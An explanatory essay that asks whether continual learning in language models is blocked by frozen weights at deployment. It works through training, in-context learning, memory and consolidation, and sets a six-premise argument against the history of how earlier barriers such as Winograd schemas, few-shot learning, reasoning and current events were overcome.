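# Frozen weights at deployment: is continual learning a different kind of barrier from those AI has already passed?

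## How a language model is trained, frozen and used

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training. The developer then stops adjusting the weights and releases the model for people to use, a stage called deployment. During deployment the weights stay fixed, or frozen.

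Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving from experience throughout its use without losing what it learned before. People do this in most jobs. Language models do it unreliably at best, and some observers blame the fact that their weights are frozen at deployment. They argue that no amount of prior training can make up for weights that never change afterwards. If so, continual learning differs in kind from the things AI used to find hard. Others reply that a system can improve with experience while its weights stay fixed. To judge between these views, we need to know fairly exactly what stays fixed in a deployed model and what changes.

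### From pretraining to release

Most leading developers keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published nearly all of them for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of making two networks, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The team also released the data and the intermediate versions.

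Pretraining comes first and takes by far the longest. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

P(next token | context, weights)

The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error. The program then calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training the larger Olmo model this way took about 44 days and covered 5.5 trillion tokens.

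Two shorter stages followed, and the weights kept changing throughout both. In midtraining, the team used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. It then used another 100 billion tokens to train the model on long documents, which extended the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) to about 65,000 tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Post-training changes the same weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains on examples of good responses, and in preference tuning, on pairs of better and worse ones. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the scores of its attempts determine how the weights change. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, splits reinforcement learning into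 two workloads, a generator that runs the model to produce attempts and a trainer that uses them to update the weights. A chat service does much the same thing as the generator but has no trainer.

The first finished version of the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days, nine of them for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Nothing in the network required training to stop then, and the team later ran reinforcement learning for longer and released the stronger result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further still. Whoever runs the model decides to freeze it, and the model people use is a copy of the weights saved at one point in a process that could have continued.

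Commercial developers also freeze their models' weights, and they promise to keep them fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier for its Claude models refers to one fixed snapshot, and any updated version ships under a new identifier. The promise covers the weights and configuration, but the software around them, such as safety filters and the procedure that picks tokens from the probabilities, can still change and slightly alter what users see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect feedback during deployment, but it affects the weights only when they train, test and release another version.

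Developers freeze the weights for practical reasons. One copy of the weights can process requests from many users in the same batch, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how giving each user separate weights would lose that efficiency. Training a network on something new can also damage its existing abilities, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing gives the developer control over behaviour too, because every safety test and outside approval applies to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this as more important than computing costs.

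### One session, step by step

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described sometimes writing essays with a language model, giving it an outline and asking for one passage at a time. The first few passages are bad. Patel then rewrites a whole paragraph, pastes it into the chat and tells the model that this is how it should have gone. The next suggestion is good, but when a new session starts, the first passages are bad again.

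When the rewritten paragraph arrives, each token passes through the network's layers, and at each layer the network multiplies and combines numbers using its weights. The temporary results, called activations, depend on the input, whereas the weights are the same for Patel as for every other user of that model. The network stores some of the activations, known as keys and values, in a key-value cache so that it can use them for later tokens without processing the earlier text again.

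The model then writes its next passage one token at a time. Each token takes one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, which draws on the cached activations of the whole conversation, including the outline, the bad drafts and the correction. In the expression above, the context has changed but the weights have not. The new context changed the probabilities, which led to a better passage. This is in-context learning, which *Panini* (2026) describes as adapting to a new task through examples or instructions in the context, without updating the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the effect widely known in 2020.

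Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that the service is stateless by default, even within a session. The application has to send the full conversation again with every new message, so the network receives a series of separate requests, each a little longer than the last. An optional feature, still in a trial version, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

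Reprocessing a long history at every turn would be slow and expensive, so services reuse the key-value cache where they can. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default cache lifetime of five minutes, renewed at each use, or an hour for a higher price, after which the company deletes the cache. If Patel goes to lunch, the cache may be gone on return, but work resumes once the application resends the transcript and the network recomputes the activations. The good passages stop only when Patel opens a new conversation and the application leaves out the old transcript.

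### Three facts under one name

People use "frozen weights" to refer to three facts about Patel's session. The weights do not change while the model is in use. The service discards the session's state (its text and activations) at the end. No process transfers what the model picked up during the session into the weights.

Discarding the state is the easiest of these to undo, because undoing it doesn't change the network. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four places where experience can persist: the text in the context, activations, external memory (notes, files or databases outside the model), and weights that still change after release. A key-value cache copied to disk still counts as activations, since only the model that computed it can use it. If a user reloads that cache, or just the transcript, the frozen model continues from where it left off. The blogger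 Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, called the problem a "Skill Issue" and suggested giving the model curated examples of such edits. Many chat products now do something similar automatically. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory of a user as information in a separate database, which the model can look up like an attached file.

Patel objects that a written summary loses much of what made the session work. When a coding tool compressed a long session into notes, it would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken effort, because the notes left out the reason for it. A full transcript avoids that loss, but transcripts accumulate and the context window is limited.

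An ordinary chat does not change a model's weights, but somebody can set up a training run to move what the model learned in context into them. This is called consolidation. A developer can collect conversations and train the next version on them. A more direct technique is context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without some text in its context as it makes with the text there. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that there is "no pathway from context to weights", which is too strong if read literally. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the state of the field, counts distillation among the promising approaches but adds that no universal recipe yet exists for carrying what a model learns in one context beyond it.

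Any one of the three facts can hold without the other two. The arrangements below are simplified, but an operator could build each of them.

| Arrangement | Weights fixed during use? | Session state discarded? | Session kept out of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat service without memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service keeps transcripts, reloads them, and trains on them overnight while the model is offline | Yes | No | No |
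| Model updates its weights for good after every exchange, and the service deletes the transcript | No | Yes | No |
| Service keeps and reloads transcripts, and updates the weights every hour from news articles alone | No | No | Yes |

The distinction matters for test-time training, which covers methods that update some of a model's weights while it is in use. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a version that works within a single sequence of text, storing information from earlier tokens in a small set of fast-changing weights. If the operator resets those weights when the sequence ends, the model starts from the same point the next day, and Patel is no better off. A model with frozen weights could help Patel more if it had a well-kept archive.

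### What counts as continual learning

The definition at the start does not mention weights. It is close to the one in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, where continual learning means that a system can keep improving throughout its existence. Older research used the term more narrowly. Hou and colleagues describe a setting in which a model learns a series of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier ones, and should have a low total error on all the tasks so far after each new one. Researchers assumed that this happened in a training stage before deployment, that the results were stored in the weights, and that the method was to compute an error and adjust the weights to reduce it. Hou and colleagues regard these assumptions as conventions of the original setting that the goal itself does not require.

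Some definitions of continual learning still require the weights to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for example, excludes memory features and document retrieval because they leave the weights unchanged. That makes sense for its purpose, because deleting a harmful document is much easier than removing a harmful behavior from a network. But requiring weight changes by definition assumes that a frozen model cannot learn continually, which is the point in dispute.

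A definition of continual learning based on results must be strict enough to exclude a notepad. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* requires that a gain survive delay and unrelated experience, give way when circumstances change, and transfer beyond the episodes that produced it. Patel's co-writer would meet this standard if it still wrote well next month after other work, adjusted when Patel's taste changed, and did better on an essay about a different subject.

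Long memory alone does not meet this standard. A system can store a correction but fail to retrieve it, retrieve it but not use it, or apply it where it does not fit. For example, the model might quote Patel's rewritten paragraph word for word and then produce another bad one. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, found that accumulated material frequently hurt performance because the systems drew false generalisations from it or held on to outdated beliefs.

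Having up-to-date facts is also a separate matter, because a model could take in the news every day and still write the same bad opening passages for Patel. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was trained on public information through July of that year, but that its knowledge was most reliable only through January. A newer version closes such a gap, and a web search often can too. A continual learner would need to cope with changing facts, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes them, along with new domains, among the kinds of change it tests.

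The remaining confusion is between continual learning and sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example. Commenting on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that current AI systems learn less well than people through reinforcement learning in two respects. They are less sample efficient, and they are less able to tell reliably whether they have done something well. Patel's model was rather sample efficient within the session, since a single rewritten paragraph was enough to improve its next suggestion, but it did not keep the improvement afterward. A system that needed a thousand such corrections and kept a little from each would be learning continually, though it would be a poor writing partner for a long time.

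## The argument that continual learning is a different kind of barrier

Language models have acquired many of the abilities that people once named as the missing ingredient in AI. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* lists general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. It is therefore natural to expect continual learning to follow. Patel put one version of this expectation to Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In-context learning emerged from pretraining without anyone designing it, so perhaps a model that developers reward for using information from earlier sessions will likewise start to keep notes, or even to fine-tune itself. Patel was repeating what others say and had no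 opinion on how likely this was.

The difference-in-kind argument is a reply to this. Someone who makes it can grant that larger models overcame every earlier barrier and still deny that they will overcome this one. It has six premises, though the last two are really conclusions:

1. Earlier barriers concerned which function a trained model computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.
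2. Scale (more weights, data and computing power in training) improves that function.
3. Continual learning requires the system itself to change with experience after training.
4. With frozen weights, no such change occurs.
5. So no amount of pretraining supplies continual learning.
6. So the record of earlier barriers falling is no evidence about this one.

The list combines claims from several authors, and no one seems to have published all six together. Optimists also use premises 1 and 2 in their case. Patel, Karpathy and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, all hold something like premise 3. Sutton is the firmest of the three on premises 4 and 5. None of them states premise 6, and Patel and Karpathy have made remarks that count against it.

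The closest thing to a complete statement of the argument is Patel's summary of Sutton's position in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. According to this summary, language models can't learn while they work, and developers will need a different architecture "no matter how much we scale". This covers premises 3 to 5 but doesn't mention weights. The wording is also Patel's own, and Patel (2025) admitted in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* to understanding Sutton much better after the conversation than during it.

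### The saxophone lesson

Premise 3 owes much of its appeal to an analogy in Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A child learns to play the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Patel thinks no child would ever learn this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

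Each new student stands for a new session with the same frozen weights, and the notes stand for the prompt. The teacher keeps replacing the student, so whatever a student felt or heard is lost unless it got into the notes. Notes are also a poor way to pass on a physical skill. If one student could stay for a hundred attempts, the lesson would go much better, and a language model in a long session is in roughly that position. Using an instrument as the example favours Patel's argument, because the jobs Patel wanted done, cleaning up transcripts and drafting essays, consist of text, and notes can record a good deal about text. Patel partly concedes this, expecting written summaries to be brittle in fields other than software engineering, where so much of the work is already text.

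Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked, and nobody had to build a training exercise for each part of the job. Patel thinks it sounds really hard for a smarter model to set such exercises for itself after some general feedback. But Patel concludes only that there is "no obvious way" to add continuous learning to models of this kind. That is weaker than premise 5, since a way may exist without being obvious, and Patel expects someone to find one.

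Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the essay, doubted that the difference was one of kind. Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning, and called AI's weaknesses in judging its own work and in sample efficiency "more like quantitative than qualitative issues". Greenblatt also thought that some simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just didn't offer it as an easy feature. This doesn't contradict premise 4, because fine-tuning changes the weights, but it makes the barrier look much lower.

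### A world too big for pretraining

Sutton argued to Patel that training in advance can never be enough, an argument Sutton calls the big world hypothesis. People become useful at work by encountering their own small part of the world, with its particular clients and habits, and nobody could have anticipated all of that and trained it in beforehand. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, Sutton adds that the world contains many other minds, so it must be far more complex than any one of them. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and one that suits one part of the world won't suit another. Sutton rejects synthetic data, which is training data generated by software, on the same grounds. He said that what mattered to him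 at that moment was what the interviewers were thinking, which no simulator could supply.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a more everyday example. A biologist at a dinner described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. A job involves a hundred such judgements a day, he argues, and they change from one day to the next, so building a training pipeline for each would not be worth it.

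These are good reasons to think that a useful worker has to keep learning, but they don't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. A model with frozen weights might look at twenty labelled slides from the new laboratory and then classify the rest correctly. In their interview, Patel told Sutton that a new employee has to retain a great deal of context about clients and the company. Sutton replied that people may talk about context only because language models have to fit it into a context window, whereas in a continual learner "it just goes into the weights". This describes the design Sutton prefers but doesn't show that other designs fail.

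Sutton also objects that a language model in conversation has no goal, and therefore nothing comparable to the reward that shows a reinforcement learning system whether it did the right thing. A system needs some such signal to learn during ordinary use. If Sutton is right, unfreezing the weights would not be enough, because a network that updated them after every reply could still lack this signal and have no way to change for the better.

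Sutton's *The Oak Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent in which every component learns continually. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a talk about it, one design goal is for the agent to grow from experience at runtime rather than from a special training phase. Yet both Sutton and Javed accept giving an agent a head start. Sutton would copy an already trained agent and let the copy keep learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want. He objects that the learning stops once people start using the model.

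### The argument in symbols

Write θ for the weights, which come from training. Let x(t) be the input at step t, and let s(t) be the state, meaning everything else that carries over from earlier steps: the text in the context, the cached activations, and any saved notes the model can read. While people use the model, two equations hold:

s(t+1) = g(θ, s(t), x(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t)

Here g is the rule that turns the old state and the new input into the next state. For a language model, that rule includes running the network, so it depends on the weights.

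Applying the second equation repeatedly gives θ(t) = θ(0) for every t, so the weights are the same on the last day of use as on the first. Neither the number of weights nor the amount of training data appears in the equation, so this part of the argument holds for models of every size. A model a thousand times larger has more weights, and training may have chosen them better, but they still don't change during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the two equations as extremes of speed, with attention, the part of the network that consults earlier text, adapting at every token and the trained weights never changing during use.

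The second equation describes a single release. When a developer trains a new version on records of how people used the old one, θ jumps to a new value. People disagree about whether a series of such jumps counts as continual learning. Javed counts the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor as an example, since the company updates it from its users' data, but considers the method inefficient because thousands of users all influence one shared model and nobody can teach their own copy. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom considers a company that trains a monthly release on successful coding sessions, and rejects this as a substitute for continual learning.

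A small program shows why premise 4 doesn't follow from the second equation. The program predicts how long a bus trip will take by averaging the trips so far. Its state is two numbers, the count of trips n and their average m. After a trip of x minutes, it replaces m with m + (x − m)/(n + 1) and then adds one to n. The code, which corresponds to θ, never changes, but the predictions improve. If trip times vary independently around a true average with variance σ², the expected squared error of m as an estimate of that average is σ²/n, so after a hundred trips it is a hundredth of what it was after one.

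If someone resets both numbers every midnight, the same code starts each morning with nothing learned from earlier trips. If instead the program can store only the last five trips, its expected squared error falls to σ²/5 and stays there, however many years it runs.

Premise 4 must therefore add that either the service discards the state or the state is too weak to carry the learning. Without this addition, the argument has no step connecting "the weights do not change" to "the system does not learn." The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the inference directly, reasoning that deployed models don't learn from their users because training and deployment are separate. This is valid under its definition, which counts only weight changes as learning. If learning is defined by results, the inference also needs the added claim about state, which theory and experiment have to test.

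### Whether the state is too weak

Karpathy's remarks in the interview with Patel mostly concern the discarding of what a model has in its context window. A model that starts with an empty context window always restarts from the same place. Karpathy suggested that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils it into its own weights during sleep. He saw no equivalent phase in language models. Such a phase would involve analysing what had happened, generating practice data from it and training on the result, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each person. Section one called this process consolidation. Karpathy therefore doubted that continual learning would emerge by itself in the way Patel had described.

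But a service that discards its state can stop doing so, as many already have by saving transcripts and notes. The argument that continual learning is a different kind of barrier therefore has to rest on a weakness that making models larger doesn't fix, rather than on a setting that an operator can switch.

Lack of room, at least in terms of raw storage, is an unlikely explanation. Patel gave Karpathy figures for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of weight storage per training token. Its key-value cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads, about 35 million times as much. At that rate, the cache for a text of a little over 400,000 tokens would take up as much space as the weights. Karpathy agreed that the contrast mattered, and compared what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of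 something read a year ago, and what is in the cache to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

Most people who think the state is too weak, though, are concerned with understanding rather than storage. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that activations can't do what millions of weight updates do. In *Guardian Angel* (2026), the writer Gwern makes a narrower claim about AI assistants that learn to produce what one particular person would, only better. Gwern expects prompting a frozen model to fail at this, partly because of the limits of context windows.

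Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains have revised something that had been true for twenty years and that all their walking depended on. The example shows what changing the "weights" of a brain can do. It is less helpful for judging what a frozen network could do with a long record of its own failures, because everyone in the example had a brain that could change.

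When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital pointed out that today's assistants store memories about their users and learn in context, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." This answer restates the second equation and treats it as the whole of premise 4. Javed was more careful and also granted the first equation. Javed said that giving a model more context changes its state, and that the model has learned in training to use a new state when it makes its next prediction, but Javed doesn't call this learning by the model.

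Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, replied that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. A commenter on Byrnes's post went further, arguing that updating the weights and updating the key-value cache differ little in principle in how they affect the next token, since either changes what the network does with the same input. The commenter thought continued scaling could plausibly lead to real continual learning, but conceded that current models are bad at it and that pretraining might not build the machinery it needs.

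That claim bears on premise 5, because θ appears inside g. Pretraining can't alter the second equation, but it alters the first by determining how well the network turns experience into a useful state. Language models acquired in-context learning this way. So if learning through the state counts, how well a trained model learns in use is part of the function it computes, and premise 2 gives a reason to expect scale to improve it. Premise 5 holds only if the state has a limit that better training doesn't raise. A better bus program could get more out of five stored trips, for instance by allowing for the weather, but it could never recover the information that fifty trips would have provided.

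Scale may also help with the other route, updating the weights. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer less interference when developers train them on new material. Pretraining could therefore make later weight updates safer, even though it doesn't carry them out. Javed is less hopeful about existing models and would train a new one from scratch, using methods that teach it to learn later without forgetting. That plan makes a different kind of pretraining part of the solution, so premise 5 would hold only for pretraining that ends with frozen weights.

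### What the earlier record is evidence of

If premise 5 is true, past successes of scale are a poor reason to expect scale to succeed here. Premise 6 is the broader claim that the whole record should be dismissed. But the record also shows how researchers fared with problems that once looked fundamental, including any that needed a new idea. Karpathy judged the remaining problems difficult but "tractable", partly based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong.

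Patel draws on the record in a similar way in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, predicting that continual learning will arrive as in-context learning did. GPT-3 made in-context learning famous, and models have kept getting better at it since. Patel expects a lab to release a partial version of continual learning, which others will copy and improve. Someone who believed premise 6 would have no reason to base this prediction on in-context learning.

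Sutton, like the optimists, appeals to AI's track record, but draws the opposite conclusion. Patel asked why developers couldn't start from a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton answered that nothing in principle rules this out, but that in practice it has always turned out badly, because researchers become attached to methods built on human knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of computing power. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the same argument. Which side the record supports depends on whether larger models alone were enough to overcome the earlier barriers, or whether researchers also had to change the method.

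## Whether earlier barriers fell to scale alone

In premise 2, scale means making a language model bigger and training it on more data. It doesn't include changes to the training procedure or to how people use the finished model. Researchers once listed each of the four abilities below as missing, and AI systems in 2026 have all four, so we can check how much scale contributed to each.

### Commonsense questions

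In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," they know it means the suitcase. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs, called Winograd schemas, as a test of machine understanding. Because the two versions differ by only a word or so, a program that guesses should get half of them right, while people get about 95%.

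*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 competition on similar pronoun puzzles scored 58%. Most entrants relied on hand-coded knowledge. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 schemas. The successful systems started from networks pretrained on large amounts of text, and their builders often fine-tuned these networks on similar puzzles. Size and procedure had changed together, so these results can't show which mattered more.

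The GPT-3 results help to separate them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this 175-billion-weight model on the same 273 schemas without fine-tuning, and it got 88.3% right. The schemas had been online for years, and 132 of them turned up in the training data. But the score was only 2.6% lower on the schemas known to be absent from that data, so memorisation probably explains little of it. On WinoGrande, a harder collection, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size and reached 70.2% without any examples in the prompt, against 94% for people. This fits premise 2 well, although pretraining had itself recently replaced hand-coded knowledge.

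In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues still counted commonsense reasoning among AI's major challenges, and they did not think solving Winograd schemas amounted to having common sense. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Leading models in 2026 routinely answer such questions correctly, and the schemas are now too easy to reveal differences between models.

### Learning a task from a few examples

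Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately say whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) had already named learning-to-learn, the use of earlier learning to pick up new tasks quickly, as an ingredient that neural networks needed. In 2019, the survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* still stated that AI "cannot rapidly generalize from a few examples" and presented few-shot learning as a new paradigm with its own methods.

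A year later, GPT-3 could do much of this without any such methods. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion. They put ten to a hundred worked examples of a task into the context and asked for the next answer, without changing the weights. Examples helped the large models more than the small ones. On a trivia test, the largest model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples as well. It could also use a made-up word in a sentence after one definition, which is close to what Marcus had asked for.

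Of the four cases, scale deserves the most credit for in-context learning. People could put examples in the prompt with GPT-2 too, but it answered only 4% of the questions in a set drawn from real web searches, while GPT-3 answered 29.9%. Brown and colleagues had thought in-context learning might improve with size, because earlier increases in size had brought steady gains.

GPT-3's learning was patchy. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. By 2026, models given a context of a million tokens were "very good at learning and adapting within that context", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

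### Multi-step reasoning

Marcus also complained that deep learning struggled to combine several pieces of information into one inference, and larger models did fall short on this problem. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) says that multi-step arithmetic and logic had "particularly challenged the scaling laws", the curves that relate a model's performance to its size and training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote that making models bigger had not been enough for such tasks.

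Their remedy needed no training. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model answered 27. When the examples included working, the model wrote out its own and got 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems.

Two variations help to explain why. The model did about as well as with no working when it wrote a row of dots instead of words before its answer, and also when it gave its answer before the reasoning. So the intermediate results have to be in the context before the model gives its answer. In the notation of the previous section, the model writes part of its own state s(t) and then uses it.

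Size still mattered, because the method helped only models of about 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse with the method than without it. The large models already had the ability, and a new way of using them brought it out.

Prompting also had limits. One way to use more computing power on a problem is to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), this raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped well before 100 attempts.

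The next improvement required a new training stage. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems on a single attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o only to 13.4%, so using more computation to answer could not replace the training. Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, suggests that o1 might be no better than a standard model when both use the same small amount of computation, but that training had made it better at using a large amount.

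*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives many more details than OpenAI published and describes something close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek applied only reinforcement learning to a base model it had already pretrained. The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no change in its size.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions and a program checked the final answers. The training method then compared each solution's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

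A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring a second reward for correct formatting), and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right solution and −0.6 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

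A base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help it, and pretraining makes that possible. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed, as their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Models of 32 billion weights and above improved a great deal. But a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics also improved, so size was not a strict threshold. That model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally fine-tuned version.

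Researchers dispute how much the new stage added to what pretraining had supplied. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. On this account, reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more likely without creating it, and can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model could do. But even if the first study is right, the pretrained models produced good reasoning among many worse answers, and it took another procedure to make it reliable. By late 2026, reasoning models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

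### Knowledge of current events

A larger model can hold more facts. On the trivia test, GPT-3, given a single example, matched a system that had been the best of its kind and could search an index of 21 million documents. But if training ends in March, even a model with a thousand times as many weights won't contain the result of an election in April.

The solution was to search for the result and put it in the context. Brown and colleagues describe this as the normal approach to factual questions even before GPT-3. One program found relevant text, and a model composed the answer from it. Not all chat models could search, however. When DeepSeek revised *DeepSeek-R1* later in 2025, the company listed the model's inability to use search engines as a limitation. It expected to fix this in the next version, since a reinforcement learning exercise for using tools would not be hard to build. AI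 assistants in 2026 routinely search the web, but their weights still go out of date.

| Ability | Larger model, more data | New training procedure | New way of using the model | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Main cause | Pretraining replaced hand-coded knowledge | Not needed | Too easy to be a useful test |
| Learning from a few examples | Main cause | Not needed | Examples in the prompt | Works over very long contexts |
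| Multi-step reasoning | Needed, but not enough | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Written working, and more of it | Proofs of long-open conjectures |
| Current events | No help with events after training | Some, to teach the use of search | Search results in the context | Routine, though the weights still go out of date |

### What the cases do to the premises

Premise 1 is that earlier barriers concerned which function a trained model computes. Few-shot learning is hard to fit into this, because a model that gets better at a task after seeing ten examples has adapted during use. Someone defending the premise could reply that GPT-3 computes one fixed function throughout, and that the examples are simply part of its input:

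answer = f(θ, examples, question)

This is true, but a model that reads a year of notes from its job before answering also computes a fixed function, f(θ, notes, question). If the previous case counts as an ordinary improvement in what a trained model computes, so does this one, and premise 1 no longer separates continual learning from the earlier barriers. If neither counts, then at least one earlier barrier concerned change during use, and premise 1 is false.

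A better defence draws on Brown and colleagues' own uncertainty about whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or only recognised tasks it had met in pretraining. They thought translation must have come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented words looked more like new learning. If recognition explains most of GPT-3's few-shot performance, few-shot learning is a poor precedent for learning on the job. Deciding this requires knowing how a network learns in context. The amount of text is also a problem, since GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens and a job produces far more.

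Reasoning, by contrast, is not a precedent for optimists who expect continual learning to arrive just by making models larger, because people had to change how they used the models and then how they trained them. Premise 2 still holds, since larger models gained more from both chain-of-thought prompts and reinforcement learning. But the same history weakens premise 6, because reasoning needed a new training stage, just as continual learning might.

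The current-events barrier is the closest parallel to the difference-in-kind argument. No amount of pretraining could put April's news into weights fixed in March, for the reason the second equation gives. Search engines overcame the barrier anyway, while the weights stayed frozen. So even if pretraining can't supply something, a system built around a frozen model may still have it. The parallel is weaker for knowledge that nobody has written down, because a search engine can't find it. An election result is easy to write down, but the judgement that Patel's editors developed about what an audience likes is much harder to record and may not fit in a document at all.

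### Whether the next change can be predicted

Amodei's view makes the distinction between scale and procedure look less important. In a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven basic factors. Four are the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that keeps working as training grows, such as predicting text or earning a reward for reaching a goal. The last two concern numerical stability. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning was now scaling just as pretraining had, first on mathematics contests and then on a wide variety of tasks. On this view, the reasoning models are another success for the same hypothesis.

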